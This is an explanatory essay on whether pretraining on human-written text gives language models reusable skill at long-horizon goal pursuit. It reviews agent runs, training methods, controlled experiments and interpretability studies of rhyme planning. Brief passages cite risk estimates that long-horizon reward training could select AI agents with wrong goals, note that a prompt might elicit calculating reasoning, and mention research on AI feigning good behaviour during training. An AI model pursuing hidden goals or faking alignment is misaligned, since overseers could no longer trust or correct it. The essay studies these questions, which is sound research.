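# Human-written text as a source of reusable models of long-horizon goal pursuit

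## The argument and its four premises

Large language models are neural networks that generate text. Developers increasingly use them as agents, which are programs that work through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line, with little human help. Some of these agents pursue one goal for hours or days. Their training begins with predicting the next words of mostly human-written documents, and researchers disagree about how much this contributes to their later ability to pursue goals. One argument is that human writing is full of people who want things and plan for them, so a language model trained on it acquires general, reusable models of how an agent pursues a distant goal. The opposing view is that predicting what agents do is different from being an agent.

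OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an example of long-horizon goal pursuit. An OpenAI employee gave the company's coding agent, Codex, an empty project folder and asked for a complete design tool. The agent, running on the model GPT-5.3-Codex, worked uninterrupted for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and produced about 30,000 lines of code. It followed a plan of milestones, ran tests and other checks after each one, and fixed any failures before moving on. Some of this steadiness came from outside the model. The employee had written the goals, constraints and completion criteria in files that the agent could reread, and had added a runbook with the instruction to fix failures at once.

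In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini left more decisions to the model. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. He supplied extensive tests but no coordinating agent and no process for managing high-level goals. Each copy picked its own next problem, usually the most obvious one, and a copy stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches. After two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, the compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system. However, new features frequently broke old ones, and the compiler still relies on an existing compiler for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, because the agents could not make their own code small enough. The agents also could not simply stop, because Carlini's script restarted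 them in an endless loop.

A model repeatedly received the state of a half-finished project, produced a next step that served a distant result, and produced a different step when a test failed. The loop, the tests and the runbook don't fully explain where that ability came from.

### From predicting text to finishing tasks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). In pretraining, the first training phase, developers run the model over a very large body of books, articles, code and forum conversations, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the text. The program generates text by drawing one token from the distribution, appending it and repeating. A base model is a model that has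 been pretrained but not trained further.

Continuing a document well takes more than knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has some version of the procedure for multiplying large numbers. A base model only continues documents, but developers can use it as a crude assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and sampling the Assistant's next turn.

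Chat training makes the assistant more dependable by reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and making harmful or mistaken ones less likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training counts reward. In the simplest form of chat training, an episode is a single reply, so training does not directly reward a choice whose benefits appear forty steps later.

Outcome-based training lengthens the episode. It is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in which the final result of a whole attempt determines the reward. For example, a coding agent might get a bug report and a copy of the software. It reads files, makes edits, runs the program and reads the errors, and an automatic check then passes or fails the result. Training changes the model's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so that the actions in successful attempts become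 more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses agent records that averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and 33 on TerminalBench, a collection of command-line tasks. The longest records reached 200 steps.

A success has to happen before training can reward it. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and any mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 0.5 per step, the chance is about one in a billion. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, addresses this scarcity of successes. Its method saves the files and the agent's context after every turn, so that a failed attempt can resume from a good intermediate state. Trained this way, Qwen3.8-27B scored 13.9 points higher on three long coding benchmarks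 than after a standard form of the same training. What outcome-based training can achieve therefore depends a good deal on what the model can already do when training starts.

In practice the training phases overlap, which makes it harder to tell where a model learned to pursue goals. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model for agent work whose late pretraining used records of software agents at work, including failed attempts. Such a model may have learned goal pursuit in pretraining, but from agents rather than people. Developers also train some of the relevant skills directly. *RIPPLE* (2026) splits error recovery into noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it and acting on the diagnosis, and gives each part its own training signal, for an average gain of 4.8 points on four software benchmarks. When an agent trained this way recovers from a mistake, the ability may come at least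 partly from the later training.

### Knowledge, competence and a goal of one's own

Long-horizon goal pursuit means choosing present steps for their effect on a result many steps away, and correcting course until the result is reached. The phrase can refer to three things, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

The least demanding is knowledge of how long-horizon goal pursuit unfolds. A model has this knowledge if it can write a believable account of a polar expedition, with supply depots laid a season ahead and a route abandoned when the ice closes. The account can be good without anyone carrying out a real expedition.

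Competence is the ability to pursue a long-horizon goal effectively in an environment that the model did not generate. The forum essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* emphasises that a competent system keeps redirecting itself towards its target whatever obstacles it meets. The essay calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, with no claim about inner states, and treats it as more or less the same thing as success on long tasks.

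A lasting goal of the model's own would carry over from one task to the next and would exist even when nobody had assigned it. Codex held to an assigned specification for 25 hours, but it could have done that without having any aim once the job was over. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses lasting goals, which a policy represents internally, plans towards and applies well beyond its training situations. The essay on wanting also touches on them when it claims that a system able to overcome obstacles need not be steering towards the target its developers trained it on.

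Researchers disagree about how to detect any of this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines tests of behaviour and tests of internal states and concludes that neither can measure goal-directedness objectively. Competence is the easiest of the three to check, since one can test, for example, whether a compiler builds Linux.

### The premises

The argument leads from knowledge to competence. It does not need the claim that models have lasting goals of their own. Its premises are these:

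1. Human-written text records goal pursuit.
2. Predicting that text well produces agent models: internal representations of some agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, which shape what the language model predicts the agent will do or write.
3. These agent models are general. The goal can change while the method stays.
4. Outcome-based training finds it easier to reuse them than to build new machinery.

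If all four premises hold, the later training that produces a capable agent mostly makes the model more likely to use an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

The first premise covers two kinds of record. Writers have purposes of their own, such as persuading, instructing or selling, and they also describe other people who pursue purposes. Both kinds bear on the second premise, which is that a model predicting text sometimes infers part of what the agent behind the text believes, wants and intends, and that this inference affects what the model writes next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is the standard statement of this premise. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a short story completed by a base model. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post. David secretly wants the post himself and gives her a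 lukewarm reference. Representing David's ambition, his need to hide it and the effect of faint praise on a candidate helps the model predict the word "lukewarm". David is a character in the broad sense used in this literature, which covers any person or other agent, real or invented, whose words and acts the model can continue. Many papers use the term "persona" instead.

A coding agent can use David's cunning only if the model can separate it from David, and premise 3 is that it can. Marks and colleagues call this kind of general skill "meta-agency". Pretraining covers many agents with different aims in different circumstances, so what the model learns should be adaptable to whatever goals and beliefs a new character has. In a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a figurative "goal slot" from a "goal-achieving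 engine" (*The goal guarding hypothesis*). He also distinguishes two ways of thinking about a system's goal-directedness (*"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*), and on the clean one the slot and the engine are easy to separate. In these terms, premise 3 is that pretraining produces something fairly clean, so the engine still runs when "make the tests pass" replaces "get the post". If the arrangement is messy, and skill at winning promotions is tied to promotions in particular, much less will transfer.

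Premise 4 is that training can adapt an existing mechanism for pursuing goals more easily than it can build a new one. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from nothing, and Marks and colleagues themselves cite programs that reached superhuman play at chess and Go from random starting weights, without any human games. But they suggest that training tends to adapt a usable mechanism if one already exists, much as evolution reworked the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. They apply this idea to chat assistants in their persona selection model, which proposes that training refines a character the base model could already simulate.

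The premises can fail separately. If only premise 4 fails, the model has an ability that later training doesn't use. If only premise 3 fails, outcome-based training might reuse agent models but gain little from them outside the situations that people write about. The conclusion also has a modest version, in which pretraining supplies the first successes and reward builds on them, and a strong version, in which later training adds hardly anything except the habit of using what the model already has. Marks and colleagues report that something close to the strong version is a common view among some developers, but add that the extent to which it is true is very poorly understood.

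### The opposing view

The core of the opposing view is that predicting what an agent would plausibly do next is different from finding actions that will achieve the result. The author of an expedition story decides what the ice does, but an agent repairing software can't decide what the tests return, so a plan that reads well may not work.

Someone who holds this view can accept premise 1 in outline, while doubting that people write down the dull middle stretches of long projects. They can also accept much of premise 2. A model may represent David's ambition, and that representation may shape the story, even if the model couldn't get anyone a job. Andreas makes a similar distinction. He notes that developers train language models only to predict the next word, and he claims only that models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts. In 2022, he listed planning and forming new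 long-term memories among the components that models at the time lacked.

The main objections are to premises 3 and 4. Against premise 3, the opposing view is that the agent models may only describe how goal pursuit looks in familiar people and plots, without containing a method that could be applied to a new goal. If so, premise 4 is weakened too, because there would be little to reuse, and training on reward would have to build the search through options, the checking and the persistence mostly from scratch.

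A reader can accept the argument while holding that predicting an agent is different from being one. Marks and colleagues describe an "operating system" view, on which the language model is a neutral simulation engine without aims, and any aims belong to the character it simulates. On this view the engine is not an agent, but the character can still plan, and its plans can affect the world through the text and commands that the model emits. The two sides need to settle whether a prediction of what a competent agent would do is itself a competent action, both at step 1 and at step 200.

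### Why the answer matters for safety

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* repeats estimates its author first presented at the beginning of 2024. He gave a 20–25% chance of a catastrophic problem from large amounts of outcome-based training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons, because such training might select for agents with the wrong goals. He put the chance at 5–10% from scaling pretrained models alone and 10–15% from reinforcement learning accidentally selecting bad characters. These are one researcher's judgements, but their ranking suggests keeping training episodes short as an obvious precaution.

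How effective that precaution is depends on the premises above. If models learn far-sighted planning only from reward over long episodes, a model rewarded only for single replies should mostly lack the ability, and a developer can limit it by keeping episodes short. If the four premises hold, the model has already learned a good part of it in pretraining. It might then be capable of far-sighted reasoning that its own training never rewarded, and a prompt that evokes a patient, calculating character, or a small amount of further training, could be enough to make it reason that way.

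## What human-written text records about pursuing goals, and what it leaves out

Few people would dispute premise 1 as stated, because many texts describe people pursuing goals. But the argument also depends on how complete those descriptions are. A full record would contain the goal, the plan, the obstacles, the revisions and the result, together with the reasoning and the many small actions that connect them, and no common kind of text contains all of these.

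### Kinds of text

In Daniel Defoe's novel *Robinson Crusoe* (1719), the castaway wants to leave his island, so he fells a cedar and spends months shaping it into a boat, but he can't move it to the water. He considers digging a canal, calculates that it would take ten or twelve years, and gives up. Later he builds a smaller boat and gets it afloat. Defoe also reports Crusoe's reasoning, including his decision to finish the first boat before worrying about how to launch it. Novelists can report any character's reasoning, which makes fiction a rich source of private thoughts, though the thoughts are invented.

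Biographies and histories cover the longest spans, from a military campaign to the rise of a company over decades. Biographers and historians know how things ended, and often know more than the people they write about. A military historian can read both sides' papers and explain a defeat by a troop movement that the losing commander never heard of. Hindsight also affects which steps they include. They may give a chapter to a decision that turned out to matter and leave out one that looked just as promising at the time.

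Manuals on strategy, negotiation or project management describe a method without tying it to one person's aims. They come closest to the general method that premise 3 requires, but they seldom show anyone applying the method badly and then recovering.

Other texts are written while the work is under way. Laboratory notebooks and program change histories list steps in the order they happened, usually with few reasons. In a bug report, the reporter describes what the program should do and what it does instead, and other people propose causes, test them and discard most of them before someone posts a fix. On forums, people describe efforts that last for years, such as restoring a car, and many of these threads stop without a conclusion. These writers, like an agent halfway through a task, don't yet know the result.

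### What the writers leave out

In Andreas's account of how a text corpus is produced, a person's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention, which leads to an utterance. The training data contain only the utterances. Andreas suggests that annotating even a small number of documents with their writers' beliefs and goals might improve language models.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) makes a similar point about reasoning. It treats web text as a compressed product of human thinking and writes the joint probability as p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z), where X is the text and Z the thoughts behind it. A language model reads two consecutive parts of a document and fills in the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from the first to the second. The expanded text then becomes training data. The reconstructed thoughts are guesses, since many trains of thought could have led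 to the same paragraph.

Writers also leave out information they used. A programmer who records "fixed the timeout" may have looked at three log files and remembered a conversation with a colleague. The record contains the action without the evidence for it, which can mislead a system that learns to imitate the action.

Researchers who build coding agents have run into these gaps. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that existing data for this kind of training do not preserve the loop in which a developer acts, observes the result, and acts again. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) uses language models to simulate a development process that could have produced a finished software project, but acknowledges that the results contain noise and probably some hallucination. Rejected options are also missing. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes planning behaviour as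 "poorly represented in existing data". To address this, the researchers added several alternative actions at each decision in records of agents at work, so that the model could learn to choose between them. All three papers offer a remedy for the gap they describe, which gives the researchers a reason to present it as large. Still, the gap is easy to confirm by looking for the reasons behind the changes in almost any software project.

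People who abandon a project seldom write about it, and successful founders publish more memoirs than bankrupt ones. A reader who relied on published accounts would overestimate how often long plans work and would see few cases where giving up was the right choice.

Fiction adds another problem, because the author decides what causes what. In many heist stories, a plan that the characters explain in advance fails, while one that the author hides from the reader succeeds, which keeps the reader interested. A predictor that learns this convention will predict heist stories better, but explaining a plan in advance doesn't make a real robbery or software project more likely to fail.

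### Ten years in 300 words

Dull intermediate steps are probably the largest omission, and the pace of fiction gives a rough measure of it. The literary scholar Underwood, in *Why Literary Time Is Measured in Minutes*, studied how quickly time passes in fiction. According to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Time Passages* (2023), readers graded 1,000 passages, and the average time described in 250 words has fallen from about a day to about an hour since the 1700s. Individual books vary far more. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* covers two billion years in fewer words than James Joyce uses for a single day in *Ulysses*.

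In an invented 300-word company profile, two sisters decide in 2010 to make their village dairy the region's main supplier of organic milk. They buy two neighbouring farms, lose their supermarket contract in 2013, start delivering to households, borrow money for a bottling plant and reach their goal in 2020. The profile covers ten years in roughly 400 tokens, or about nine days per token. The 25-hour Codex run described earlier used about 13 million tokens, or roughly half a million an hour. At the profile's pace, the whole run would take up about a tenth of one token.

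A predictor can learn something about the steps between the recorded events, but only what helps it predict the text. Let s be the sisters' situation after they lose the contract, s′ the next event in the profile, and z the unrecorded steps of the months between. Then

p(s′ | s) = Σ_z p(z | s) p(s′ | z, s).

Training on the profile adjusts only the left-hand side, which a model can get right with a crude or mistaken idea of z. Knowing that a dairy without its main customer runs short of cash and has milk to sell helps the model predict household deliveries. Being able to plan a delivery route doesn't improve its predictions, because nothing later in the profile depends on the route.

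Other documents cover the finer steps, such as guides to planning delivery routes and forum threads by people whose banks refused them a loan. A model trained on all of these has material at every timescale, from a decade to an afternoon. But few documents connect these timescales by showing, for example, someone deciding whom to call on a Tuesday morning because of a target ten years away. Learning to pursue long-term goals from text therefore depends largely on whether a model can combine skills for short tasks from some documents with outlines of long projects from others. This is hard to test with ordinary pretraining data because nobody can check everything they contain.

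### A controlled test of what recorded behaviour teaches

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training models from random starting weights on data they generated. Each task gives the model a target item, such as a "starquench vial" in a world of fantasy alchemy, and an inventory of materials, some of them useless. During pretraining, the model has to learn the recipes that determine which materials combine into which items. At each turn it picks some materials, and the environment returns a new item or nothing. An attempt fails if the model hasn't made the target within 20 steps. Two other worlds, livestock farming and electronic assembly, work the same way. Short tasks need one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The researchers gave each model eight attempts at each of 1,440 tasks.

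They first varied whether the records spelled out how each step changes the situation. One model learned from actions alone, and another from records that also stated, before each action, the current goal, its recipe and the ingredients still missing. Including this reasoning raised the share of successful attempts from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39.3 percentage points on middle tasks and by 45.8 on long ones. The model trained on actions alone learned faster at first but levelled off lower. Its records resemble a terse project log that leaves out the writer's private reasoning. If the result carries over to real text, missing reasoning reduces success most on long tasks.

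In an experiment directly relevant to the dairy example, Men and colleagues tested whether a model that knows all the short steps can chain them into longer tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the three worlds.

| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 89.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| All short and 5% of middle tasks | 92.5 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
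| All short and middle tasks | 98.0 | 87.7 | 1.7 |
| All short and middle tasks, half of long tasks | 98.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

Knowing the steps was not enough, since even the model that completed nearly 88% of its attempts at tasks of six to eight steps almost always failed at tasks of nine or more. Training on a few complete examples of long tasks helped. When the researchers added 5% of the available long tasks to a training set with all the short and middle ones, the share of long tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.7% to 11.5%.

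These numbers are probably less precise than they look. Adding 5% of the long tasks also cut success on middle tasks from 87.7% to 41.6%, and adding half of them brought it back to 88.1%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Part of the collapse on long tasks may also occur because neural networks generally have difficulty with sequences longer than any they trained on. Books and code at least give a model long sequences to train on, even if few of them are records of plans.

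The result is mildly encouraging for human text because it suggests that a corpus needs some complete records of long efforts, but perhaps not many. Detailed logs and long forum threads may fill that role. When the training budget is fixed, however, long records leave less room for other text. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) found that longer chains of reasoning favoured spending a larger share of the budget on separate facts, because each long chain leaves less room for them.

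In their third experiment, Men and colleagues mixed good records with bad ones. A model trained on four styles of good record succeeded in 79.3% of attempts, averaged over all task lengths. With four good and four bad styles, the success rate fell to 26.1%, and with four good and eight bad, to 15.2%. On long tasks, the model with four bad styles succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers conclude that imperfect pretraining data severely damage long-horizon planning because early mistakes accumulate.

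That conclusion may be too broad for human text. The bad records contained poor choices, but they also left out the reasoning, with only the remark "Direct selection from current inventory" before each action. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, the bad records also displaced good ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes. A model that reproduces the mix of styles in its training data will also start many attempts in the careless style, even if it has learned the careful one.

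Human records of failure usually mark the mistake as a mistake and show the recovery. In a bug report, for example, someone tries a fix, sees that it doesn't work, says so and tries another. Men and colleagues recommend adding records of error correction, since their models very rarely reached the target after a wrong step. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which the training data for an agent model called ROME included corrected failures to teach it to recover from errors.

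### Tracing reasoning back to documents

The recipe worlds are tidy and artificial. To find out what real documents contribute, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked backwards from a model's answers to the text behind them. The exact method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the two, which costs far too much for millions of documents. They used influence functions instead, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. The estimate has the form

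I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) for the training loss on document x, f for the loss on the answer, and H for the curvature of the overall training loss.

The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents by how much each influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never did. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question, such as finding the slope of a line, tended to influence answers to other questions of the same type. Many of the top documents showed how to solve such a problem, in words or in code.

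So models can take a method from documents and apply it to new numbers, a small version of what premise 3 claims. But the tasks were two-step arithmetic, slopes and simple linear equations, and the documents could show every step. Ruis and colleagues also found that methods transferred only between problems of the same type. Their result makes it more plausible that a model learns something usable from a manual, but it is little evidence that the same is true of histories and biographies, which leave out most of the steps.

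Later work has not extended this tracing to long tasks. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) reviews that work and reports that other studies also found that models' use of training data looks like memorisation for facts and generalisation for reasoning. It adds that attribution works poorly when a model performs near chance. This is a serious obstacle for long tasks, because a base model may almost never finish one, leaving few successes to trace.

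Another approach is to add one kind of text to training and see what improves. Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) did this in *SPT* with public "skills", packages of instructions that tell an AI agent how to use a tool or carry out a workflow. They continued training models on these packages before the usual agent training. The resulting agents performed better than agents whose models had been trained on general text or records of agents at work instead. This supports the idea that written procedures can teach methods, although people write skills for agents and may make them more explicit than manuals for human readers.

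Some of what helps a model pursue long-horizon goals may not depend on human goals. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), small language models that were first trained briefly on an abstract memory task later learned faster to reason over long chains of facts. An algorithm generated the task data, which contained no people or plans. The ability to keep track of many steps could therefore come partly from the structure of code, mathematics or other regular text, with stories and histories adding knowledge of what people typically want and try.

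### Text that people did not write

All of this assumes that people wrote the text, which is less and less true of recent training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for pretraining. They estimate that about 24% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lowest on the best-connected sites, at 11.6%, and reached 27.5% on the least connected. These figures count every page with any such text, so the share of words is probably lower. Developers also filter the web before they train on it, so a model's training data may contain more or less AI text than the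 archive does.

Developers add other machine-written text on purpose. Much of it enters during mid-training, a phase between general pretraining and later training on tasks. Some of it consists of agents' records of their own thoughts, actions and results. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) lists 200 billion tokens of such records, including 70 billion from running code and 60 billion from long research tasks. *Youtu-LLM* reports 70 billion tokens of coding records alone. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a training mixture with 39.4 billion tokens of agent records. In an early sample of 859,176 of these records, about a third ran for more than 20 turns, but only 1.6% ran for more than 100.

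These records contain much of what human text leaves out, because the agent writes down its reasoning and the software saves every action and reply. *SWE-Universe* (2026) used 500,000 records totaling 30 billion tokens, or about 60,000 tokens per successful software task. By comparison, the dairy profile covered ten years in about 400 tokens. However, the *SWE-Universe* records include only successes, so they repeat a bias of human memoirs. *Youtu-LLM* reduces this bias by keeping failed attempts.

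All this makes it harder to say how much of a base model's skill comes from human writing, especially since AI-written text itself derives from human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for example, produced its synthetic data by having a language model rephrase web documents or write textbooks from outlines based on them. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further and has models write all the training text. A model trained this way might still learn human methods of planning, but from text in which another model has filled in the missing steps.

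A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before 2022. The models Andreas discussed that year come close, but they were too weak at planning to show what human text alone can teach about long tasks.

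## How a text predictor comes to represent goals and plans

The models of 2022 were weak at long tasks, but they can still help test premise 2. Andreas divides the premise into two claims: that a model sometimes forms a partial representation of an author's or character's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation affects what the model predicts next. The second claim needs its own evidence because a network can contain information it never uses.

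### David's reference, with numbers

Invented numbers for the story about Linda and David show how much a model could gain by inferring a goal. Suppose the story hasn't yet revealed what David wants. Before David answers Linda's request, a reader gives a probability of 0.7 that he wants to help her and 0.3 that he wants the post himself. If he wants to help, he writes a lukewarm reference with probability 0.1, since some people are simply bad at praise. If he wants the post, the probability is 0.6. The reference turns out to be lukewarm. By Bayes' rule,

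p(wants the post | lukewarm) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72,

which leaves 0.28 for the possibility that he wants to help.

This changes the forecast of what he does next. Suppose he applies for the post with probability 0.8 if he wants it and 0.05 if he wants to help Linda. Before the reference, the chance that he applies is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.28. After it, the chance is 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.05, or 0.59.

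Over many stories with a lukewarm reference at this point, the average pretraining loss (−log p, with natural logarithms) for predicting whether David applies would be 0.89 for a model that did not use the reference and 0.68 for one that updated on it. Training therefore favours a model that keeps some record of what David wants, even though nobody has labelled his motives.

However, a model could reach 0.59 without representing David's motives. If lukewarm references often come before rival applications in the training data, the model could learn that association and make the same forecast. The arithmetic shows that modeling agents would help a network predict, but it takes experiments to find out whether networks do this.

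### Evidence that models infer what an author believes and wants

Andreas's experiment uses an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles lists ten propositions that its author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict this text. Although the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, about two thirds of the articles the network generated were consistent with one of the two coherent kinds of author. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one coherent kind, it produced text of that kind 89% of the time.

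The studies of natural text that Andreas surveys also look for a representation and then change it. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and forcing that neuron to an extreme value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This was an early, simple version of the control that character features can have over a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. In 2021, Li and colleagues studied models on text adventures and laboratory procedures. Their classifiers recovered facts about the described situation, such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97% accuracy. When they changed the representation of a beaker from full to empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

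Andreas's evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people online usually answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. The share rose to 58% when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who answers after careful deliberation and included truthful answers to unrelated questions. A prompt full of conspiracy theories reduced it to less than 20%.

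These results support premise 2 better for beliefs than for goals. The encyclopedia's writers don't want anything, liking or disliking a product is a very simple attitude, and the Professor Smith prompt stated the goal outright, so the model didn't have to infer it. Still, the encyclopedia network and the review network were trained only to predict text, so later training can't explain what they represented.

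Andreas himself describes the findings as narrow and useful for particular tasks, not as general-purpose representations of beliefs, desires or intentions. He gives several reasons for caution. A model that learns a hidden variable without labels often settles on the wrong one. Models at the time could take in only a few thousand tokens, too few to describe a person's whole state of mind. A network also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas standard planning algorithms can search through branching options for as long as necessary. A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate steps, but these take up space that could be used to describe the agent.

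### Three depths of agent model

A model might represent a goal-directed character in any of three ways, but only the deepest would give an agent a reusable method.

The shallowest way a text predictor can represent goal pursuit is to copy how goal-seekers sound. Such a model can write an ambitious character who talks about patience and timing. To test for this ability, researchers could have the model continue the character's monologue and ask readers whether the character sounds right. A convincing monologue would not show that the character's actions fit his ambition.

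A model attributes a goal to a character when it uses that goal to predict what the character does. We can test for this by changing a fact that bears on the goal and leaving the rest of the wording alone. Suppose David writes a lukewarm reference for someone seeking a post, which suggests that he wants the post himself. If the story mentions early on that he has just accepted a job abroad, the reference is much weaker evidence that he wants the post, and the model should assign a lower probability to his applying.

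The deepest level is computing what would serve the goal in the circumstances. The test for this is to give a familiar character an unfamiliar goal. Suppose David wants Linda to come exactly second, because the runner-up gets a pay rise and stays in his team. The committee has given Linda five points and her two rivals six and nine, and a reference adds between zero and five, so David needs to write a letter worth two or three. A model that has only learned what schemers do in office stories will write faint praise, which leaves her last or level with the weaker rival, while one that has only learned what loyal colleagues do will write a glowing letter, and she will win.

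Premise 3 depends on this ability to compute. A determined tone does little to help an agent repair an unfamiliar program, and correctly identifying the user's goal doesn't tell it which file to edit. Most of the evidence that Andreas surveys concerns attribution. The beaker experiment comes closest to showing computation, since the models chose actions that suited the edited situation. But avoiding an impossible action is much easier than finding a useful one.

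One of Andreas's sample texts looks more promising as evidence of planning. Syd eats a colleague's lunch from the office freezer, and the model has Syd refill the lunchbox from a vending machine so that the colleague won't notice. The model may have worked out this solution, or it may have reproduced a common plot. The sample also comes from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so it is weak evidence about base models.

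### Choosing a word before reaching it

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have looked for goal-directed computation on a much smaller scale, where the goal is to produce a particular word. Someone who writes "an" in "someone who handles financial records is an accountant" already has the noun in mind, and a model has to anticipate that noun to predict the article well. What a writer plans to say affects the words that come before it, so training a model to predict text can reward it for working out where a sentence is going.

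Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two causal conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the model's internal state isn't enough, because a researcher could probably do that with a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning.

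The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model rather than a base model. As Jacopin (2026) describes in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, and it wrote one ending in "rabbit". At the line break, six tokens before the rhyme, they found active features (patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts) for both "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" and changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In a further test on 25 poems, they inserted a feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

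Inserting a word is a small-scale example of premise 3, because the target changes while the procedure for writing towards it stays the same. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

Their own study covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, all but one in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They measured the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the activity at the end of a new first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. For example, a second line that had continued "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word of each couplet and had the model fill in the missing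 word. The original rhyme returned more often than chance, so the model had written the rest of the second line to lead up to it. Base models also showed this planning across one line of verse, though the effects were weaker than in tuned models, and weaker in small models than in large ones.

Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Changing the rhyme features often changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models therefore planned forward, by choosing a rhyme in advance, but did not plan backward, by choosing earlier words to fit it. On the "a" or "an" task, which requires planning only one word ahead, the 14-billion-parameter model was right most of the time, and switching off its "accountant" features made it worse at choosing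 "an". They also activated features for words such as "night" in simple prose. Sometimes the model built a suitable phrase such as "in the night", but even with the largest model only 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it. They tested only the behaviour of the base versions, which did slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing between "a" and "an", and worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum.

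Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish information present in a model from information the model uses. They studied models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme well from the internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of its lines. The others kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote. Maar and colleagues found that they could steer Gemma-3-27B at the line break in both its base and tuned versions, so chat training probably didn't create this mechanism.

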